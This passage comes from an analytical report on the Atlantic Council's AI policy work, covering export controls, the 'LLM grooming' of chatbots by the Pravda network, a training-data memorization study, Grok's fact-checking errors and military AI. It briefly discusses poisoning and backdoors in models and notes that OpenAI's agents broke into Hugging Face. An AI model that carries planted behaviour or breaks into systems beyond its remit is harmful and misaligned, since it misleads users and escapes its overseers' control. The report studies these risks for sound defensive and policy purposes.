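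Its main proposal for dealing with dangerous models is that the United States develop them first. A lead would give American companies and agencies time to strengthen their defenses before an adversary gains the same abilities. This approach could work against foreign hackers if AI companies warn defenders early. It does not help when the danger comes from an American model, as in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

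The center addressed control more directly in September, when it published *AI is sprinting past human control*, by Evi Fuelle and Pan, who had worked on five chapters of the commission's report. They argue that frontier AI has exposed the limits of today's tests and that the country needs a national system for checking whether AI is safe and reliable.

### DeBlanc-Knowles on public trust

DeBlanc-Knowles wrote about trust in March, three months before the commission put it first among its findings. Her Atlantic Council article, *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), concerns the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. She thinks the dispute exposed a "fraying social contract" among AI companies, the government and the public. In the summary alongside her DFRLab biography,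 she warns that AI could quickly become a partisan issue if leaders treat public skepticism as "noise to be managed" and fail to learn from it.

By that standard, the commission did only moderately well. It cites a Stanford report in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. It accepts that people have real reasons to worry about jobs, children and energy bills, and it would make data centers pay the full cost of any infrastructure that serves only them. But it calls the water issue "largely overhyped" and recommends education campaigns that compare data centers with farms and golf courses. That comes close to treating public concern as noise to be managed, although the commission concedes that water can be scarce in some regions.

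The commission gives the Anthropic dispute one sentence, even though an Anthropic executive was a member. It notes that no federal law defines which government uses of AI are permissible, but it does not say what such a law should let the military do.

### Should American companies sell advanced chips to China?

DeBlanc-Knowles takes a firmer position on chips than the commission does. In December 2025, when Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, she argued that such sales endanger American leadership. Her argument is about total computing power, which companies need to train models and run them for customers. The United States has more of it than China, but every advanced chip a Chinese company buys adds to China's total, so large sales would shrink the American lead.

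Joseph Webster and Frank Willey argue in the commission's energy chapter that if sales to China raise the price of chips, American companies will have less money for data centers and for the power plants that supply them. They cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that chips make up about 44 percent of what AI developers spend on hardware and energy.

In the chapter on supply chains, however, the commission wants export controls that limit China without hurting "the commercial viability of US companies" or alienating allies. It notes that the H200 decision caused a debate in Washington but does not take a side.

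The opposing view is that the United States wins when the rest of the world builds AI with American technology. In her contribution to *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), deBlanc-Knowles called the H200 decision a clear endorsement of this view. She expected Washington to push more exports of American AI, but thought China might still win the global market with free models and ready-made applications.

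ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, defended selling China the H20, a less advanced chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. It agreed that the most advanced chips should stay out of China's military systems, but thought that blocking the H20 went too far because the restrictions cost Nvidia $5.5 billion and gave Chinese competitors an opening. A Brookings commentary argues that bans push China to develop its own chips, which will eventually weaken American leadership.

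ITIF's argument is weaker for the H200, which is a better chip. The Brookings argument depends on China trying less hard to replace American chips if it can buy them. That is doubtful, since Scott writes in the same set of forecasts that the Chinese Communist Party is already urging local companies to use domestic technology. If Beijing does so whether or not American chips are available, H200 sales would give China more computing power now and do little to slow its chip industry. DeBlanc-Knowles therefore seems to have the better case on advanced chips, though the damage to Nvidia's sales is a real cost.

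### Did the companies have too much influence?

An obvious objection to the commission is that AI companies helped shape AI policy. Nvidia and AMD make the chips that export controls restrict, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic build models that federal standards would cover. Six of the 13 members from companies worked in government affairs, public policy or external affairs, so influencing policy was part of their job. At least five of the companies also gave money to the Council in 2025.

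The Council answers that its own experts and contributors wrote the report. It names each chapter's authors, of whom only Brookie is a commissioner, and cites its Intellectual Independence Policy. The report asks readers not to attribute the recommendations to any one member or institution, and the Atlantic Council's *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the members do not necessarily endorse the findings.

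This is good evidence that the companies did not draft the text, but they could still influence it, because the recommendations "reflect the Commission's collective deliberations," in which the companies took part. The disclaimer also means that readers cannot tell which companies accept the call for mandatory standards, and that no company has to defend it.

The commission's recommendations would help technology companies in some ways and hurt them in others. Making data centers pay for their own power infrastructure would cost Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft money. The commission also wants federal buyers to get better at holding contractors accountable, which could make business harder for Ash's company. But members would gain from faster federal purchasing, tax credits for adopting AI and government help in selling American AI abroad, and standards without penalties would require little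 of them. A panel with more academics, union leaders and safety researchers might have agreed about research money and visas, but it would probably have pushed for stricter standards.

The commission reached people who could act on its advice. Young and Hickenlooper spoke at the report's launch on June 1, as did the European Union's ambassador to Washington and Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs. Their presence shows interest, but not agreement with the recommendations. The report's influence will also be hard to judge, because the commission often supports work the government had already started or planned. One example is the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI and government data for scientific discovery, which Trump launched in the same month as the commission.

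## How do the disinformation, cybersecurity and defense centers approach AI?

DFRLab studies how propagandists use AI and how chatbots pass on false claims. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative works on the security of AI systems themselves, while the Scowcroft Center focuses more on how AI affects military power. Of the three, DFRLab has gathered the most evidence of its own and faced the fiercest political attacks.

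### DFRLab on propaganda and chatbots

DFRLab conducts open-source investigations, which use evidence that anyone can look up, such as social media posts, website registrations and archived web pages. An investigator might notice that two news sites publish the same articles at the same minute, check who registered the sites, and publish the evidence so that others can repeat the steps. DFRLab also trains people around the world to do this work and calls them "Digital Sherlocks".

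Much of its work on AI concerns the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, often in machine translation. By the end of 2025, the network had published more than 3.7 million articles aimed at over 110 countries and regions, according to DFRLab (2025). Researchers suspect that it publishes partly for AI models, which learn from text on the web and search it for answers. They call this tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

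DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from March 2025, looked for signs that the network was working. With CheckFirst, a Finnish company, the lab found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About half were on the Russian Wikipedia, and 133 were on the English Wikipedia. The researchers then tried ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. All four would direct users to the network without a warning, even though some of the sources they cited identified it as a Russian operation.

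These results show that Pravda links had spread, but not that they had changed what people believed. The researchers called the chatbot test "simple" and did not report how often a chatbot cited Pravda in answer to an ordinary question. People can also use Pravda links to counter disinformation. On X, most of the 153 user-written fact-checks that mentioned Pravda sites did so to debunk false claims, and editors of the Ukrainian Wikipedia used many of their Pravda links in articles about the war, including articles on Russian losses.

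### Has propaganda reached the training data?

If a chatbot finds propaganda through search, its developer can fairly easily block the website. Propaganda in the training data is harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) examined the training data problem. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, which adds roughly two billion pages a month.

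It then tested whether a model had memorized any of the material. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. A base model only continues text and lacks the later training that would make it an assistant, so it is more likely to reproduce memorized text.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
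|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not testable, because most of it is newer than the model |
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT on American "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
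| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty shells without the article text | No |
| Chinese state television's press release, carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run. The Doppelgänger result shows that a model may not memorize material even when thousands of pages of it are archived. Meta filters its data before training, and DFRLab could not see what the company had removed.

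DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in that Llama had memorized some state propaganda, but the lab did not test whether a chatbot would repeat the biolabs story when asked about it. A model can complete a false article from its first sentence and still answer a direct question correctly. There are also no results yet for the Pravda network, whose 40,000 pages equal about 0.002 percent of one monthly crawl.

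The lab has two answers to the point about size. The first is that a small amount of propaganda could make up much of what a model learns about subjects that few other outlets cover, or in languages with little text online. The second is an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The first answer is better, because the experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing their account of a war.

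DFRLab also believes that once a model has absorbed propaganda, the only fix is to retrain it entirely. This seems too strong, since developers regularly change how a finished model answers by training it further. DFRLab's main recommendation does not depend on this claim. The lab wants developers, especially the smaller companies and makers of open models that rely most on public data, to check archives such as Common Crawl and filter out harmful material before training.

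### Grok's fact-checks and AI-made news

A chatbot can also mislead people without any propagandist trying to influence it. When Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, many people on X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether videos they saw were real. For DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Esteban Ponce de Leon and a colleague collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published from June 12 to 15. They used another AI model to pick out those about the war, nearly 130,000 in all. Almost half of the posts about the war dealt with checking claims and identifying fakes.

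The researchers looked most closely at an AI-generated video of a ruined airport in Tel Aviv, which had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first, 31 percent of the replies said the airport was damaged, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok became more accurate after X users attached a correction to the post, because it began citing the correction.

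The 31 percent error rate applies to one video, not to all 130,000 posts. In more than 170 replies about another viral rumor, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. The study is also a year and a half old, and models have improved greatly since then. Still, a better model might share the weakness seen in the airport case. Grok had accurate news reports of real strikes on Israel, and in a similar case it took such reports as evidence that a fake video was genuine.

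DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) describes 26 channels in English and Russian with synthetic voices, invented headlines and, on five of them, AI-generated news anchors. One falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Researchers Iryna Adam and Eto Buziashvili linked the channels through duplicate videos, similar names and shared changes of subject. Eight channels had stopped posting and started again at the same time. At least one had left a chatbot's suggested edits in its video descriptions.

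The channels had over 1.8 billion lifetime views, more than half of them on a single channel. Some accounts had existed for years before the network began its current activity in the summer of 2025, so the count may include views of older videos unrelated to AI or the war. DFRLab does not attribute the network to a government. Advertisements ran on the videos, so the simplest explanation is that someone wanted money, though the researchers could not establish whether the channels received any of the advertising revenue. On the day DFRLab published its findings, 23 of the 26 channels were still active.

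AI is only one of DFRLab's subjects. Most of the reports it published between July and November 2026 concern Russian influence operations, particularly those around Armenia's elections.

### Does this research aid censorship?

Republicans have accused DFRLab of helping the government silence Americans. In a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, House members McCaul, Mast and Issa (2023) charged the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, with "subsidized censorship" through grants to DFRLab and other groups. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) traces the wider theory behind this charge. Its believers think agencies, academics, nonprofits and technology companies jointly suppress conservative speech under the pretext of fighting disinformation. The theory spread for a decade on far-right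 blogs and podcasts before it influenced policy under Trump, whose State Department closed the center's successor office in 2025.

One piece of evidence is an email of July 31, 2020, quoted by Fox News, in which Brookie wrote that "we just set up an election integrity partnership at the request of DHS/CISA", meaning the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. The partnership was a group of researchers who tracked false claims about the 2020 election. The department was then part of Trump's administration, which makes a plot against conservatives less likely. The Election Integrity Partnership replied that it had held daily webinars around the election and published a 290-page report. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't explain why Brookie wrote that DHS/CISA had requested the partnership.

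The other piece of evidence is a list of about 40,000 accounts that DFRLab sent to Twitter because it suspected links to Hindu nationalism. The list was badly wrong. *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists*, a Twitter Files report by the journalist Matt Taibbi, quotes Americans on the list who had no connection to India. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of safety, checked a sample and found that virtually all seemed to be real people. Brookie denied using tax money to track Americans. He also said that the lab's grants from the Global Engagement Center had "an exclusively international focus", which may be true.

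The dispute also went to court in May 2023, when two activists sued the Atlantic Council and several other organizations and researchers. In *VICTORY*, America First Legal celebrates an early ruling in which a federal judge in Louisiana refused to dismiss the case and let the plaintiffs demand documents. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reports that the case was later dismissed. Renée DiResta, one of the defendants, calls the whole theory behind the suit a hoax in *Happy July 4 we beat Stephen Miller in court* and stresses that the defendants were private actors. Techdirt also cites the Supreme Court's rejection of a related case against the Biden administration, but the Court decided that case on standing and did not rule on whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

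The critics are right that DFRLab took government money, worked with a government agency and flagged real people by mistake. Calling this censorship is much harder to justify, because Twitter made its own decisions and left many of the accounts on the list alone. The same issue could return with AI if developers follow DFRLab's advice and filter propaganda out of their training data. Someone would have to decide what counts as propaganda, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice an error on the scale of the Twitter list.

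### The Cyber Statecraft Initiative on securing AI

Trey Herr's main contribution to the AI debate is a February 18, 2025 article, *What's missing from the AI debate? Patience*, which DFRLab lists among the initiative's publications. Herr describes an AI industry that is changing quickly and feeding its own growth, and he wants the people debating it to be more patient. This differs from the slowdown that AI companies proposed in September 2026, which concerned the speed of the technology. Patience in policy is appealing because a rule written for this year's models may not suit next year's. But it has also become riskier since Herr wrote, because faster progress leaves less time to correct a mistake.

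Other authors have produced the initiative's more detailed work on AI. *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Justin Sherman's brief of September 2025, describes a similar problem of shifting attention, in which policymakers tend to concentrate on one kind of AI data and then move on to the next (Sherman, 2025). In 2017, for instance, the focus was training data. Sherman proposes that they look at all the data in the supply chain together. A short Atlantic Council memo on his brief, also titled *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), names seven components. The table explains each one and gives a common example of what can go wrong.

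| Component | What it is | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The material a model learns from | Someone plants false or malicious text in it |
| Testing data | The material developers use to measure a model | Answers leak into training and inflate the scores |
| Model | The trained system itself | Someone hides a harmful behavior in it |
| Model architecture | The design of the network | A rival steals the design |
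| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | A thief copies them and runs the model without safeguards |
| Application programming interface (API) | The channel through which other programs use a model | An attacker gets hold of a customer's access key |
| Software development kit (SDK) | The tools for building products on a model | A corrupted tool infects every product built with it |

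Sherman advises using ordinary data security where it is good enough and developing new protections only for risks specific to AI. Encryption, for example, can protect stored training data from thieves, but it doesn't protect against a "neural backdoor", a hidden behavior that someone implants in a model and a particular input can later trigger.

This distinction also applies to DFRLab's findings on the Pravda network. Encryption would not protect a developer from the network's articles, because they are already false when the developer collects them from the open web. The developer needs to know where the data came from and whether to trust it. Sherman's framework helps a company see which of the seven components it has neglected, but not which one to secure first on a limited budget.

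Sara Ann Brackett defines the supply chain more broadly, to include raw materials and manufacturing, in her chapter for the Commission on AI, Brackett (2026), *Supply chain*. For the initiative, she has written about cloud security and about what AI labs owe to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. AI companies depend on this software like everyone else, and their models can now find flaws in it faster than a few volunteers can repair them.

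Her colleague Jen Roberts argues that AI controls fail when they are based on countries. Such controls assume that a government can identify where a company, its computers and its customers are. But a company can open a subsidiary abroad or rent computing power in another country, and anyone can download an open model. This is a practical objection to some export controls, though a control that only delays a rival may still be worth having, which is how deBlanc-Knowles sees the limits on advanced chips.

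### Kroenig and Pavel on AI and military power

Matthew Kroenig mainly studies nuclear strategy and rivalry between great powers. He usually treats AI as one of several new technologies, and he has written much less about it than Kempe or deBlanc-Knowles.

Kroenig's best-known argument with a bearing on AI, made in his 2020 book *The Return of Great Power Rivalry*, is that democracies tend to win long contests with autocracies. He traces the pattern from ancient Greece to the Cold War. In his view, open societies let people profit from new ideas, attract money and talent from abroad, and find it easier to keep allies. He therefore expects the United States to out-innovate China.

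American companies still make the most capable AI models, which gives this argument some support. But Kroenig's claim is about averages over long periods, and an autocracy can lead in one important technology for years, as China already does in open models. His reasons also apply only while a democracy stays open. If the United States makes it harder for foreign engineers to immigrate, as the Commission on AI fears, it gives up part of the advantage he describes.

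In *Will disruptive technology cause nuclear war?*, a 2018 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kroenig and Bharath Gopalaswamy argue that the risk of nuclear war from a new technology depends mainly on who gets it. Most specialists ask instead whether the technology threatens a country's second strike, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. If AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, for example, a country might fear losing its weapons and be tempted to use them first. Kroenig and Gopalaswamy reason that wars often follow sudden shifts in power. If Russia or China gained a large military advantage from AI, it might attack a neighbor, and the conflict could become nuclear. If the United States and its allies kept the advantage, they would have no such reason to attack, because they are broadly satisfied with the present order.

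This argument leads to much the same conclusion as Kempe's columns, that American leadership in AI makes the world safer. Its weak point is that China and Russia may not regard the United States as a satisfied power. Their behavior in a crisis depends on what they fear, so an American advantage could still push them to fire early.

Barry Pavel sees more danger in the technology itself than Kroenig does. While he ran the Scowcroft Center, he and Christian Trotti argued in Defense One in 2021 that new technology would erode nuclear deterrence. He did his main work on AI after leaving for the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the Pentagon. In *AI and Geopolitics*, a 2023 paper on how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations, Pavel and his RAND colleagues raise the possibility that AI could itself become an actor in world politics. Kroenig's argument doesn't allow for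 this, since he treats technology as something that one government or another controls.

The Scowcroft Center has since come closer to Pavel's concern. Its March 2026 paper on NATO and military AI warns of accidents and escalation. AI can help commanders by sorting through intelligence faster than any staff could, but that speed leaves them less time to notice that a warning is false. Two automated systems could also react to each other before anyone intervenes. Such accidents could happen whichever side was ahead, so an American lead would not be enough to prevent them.
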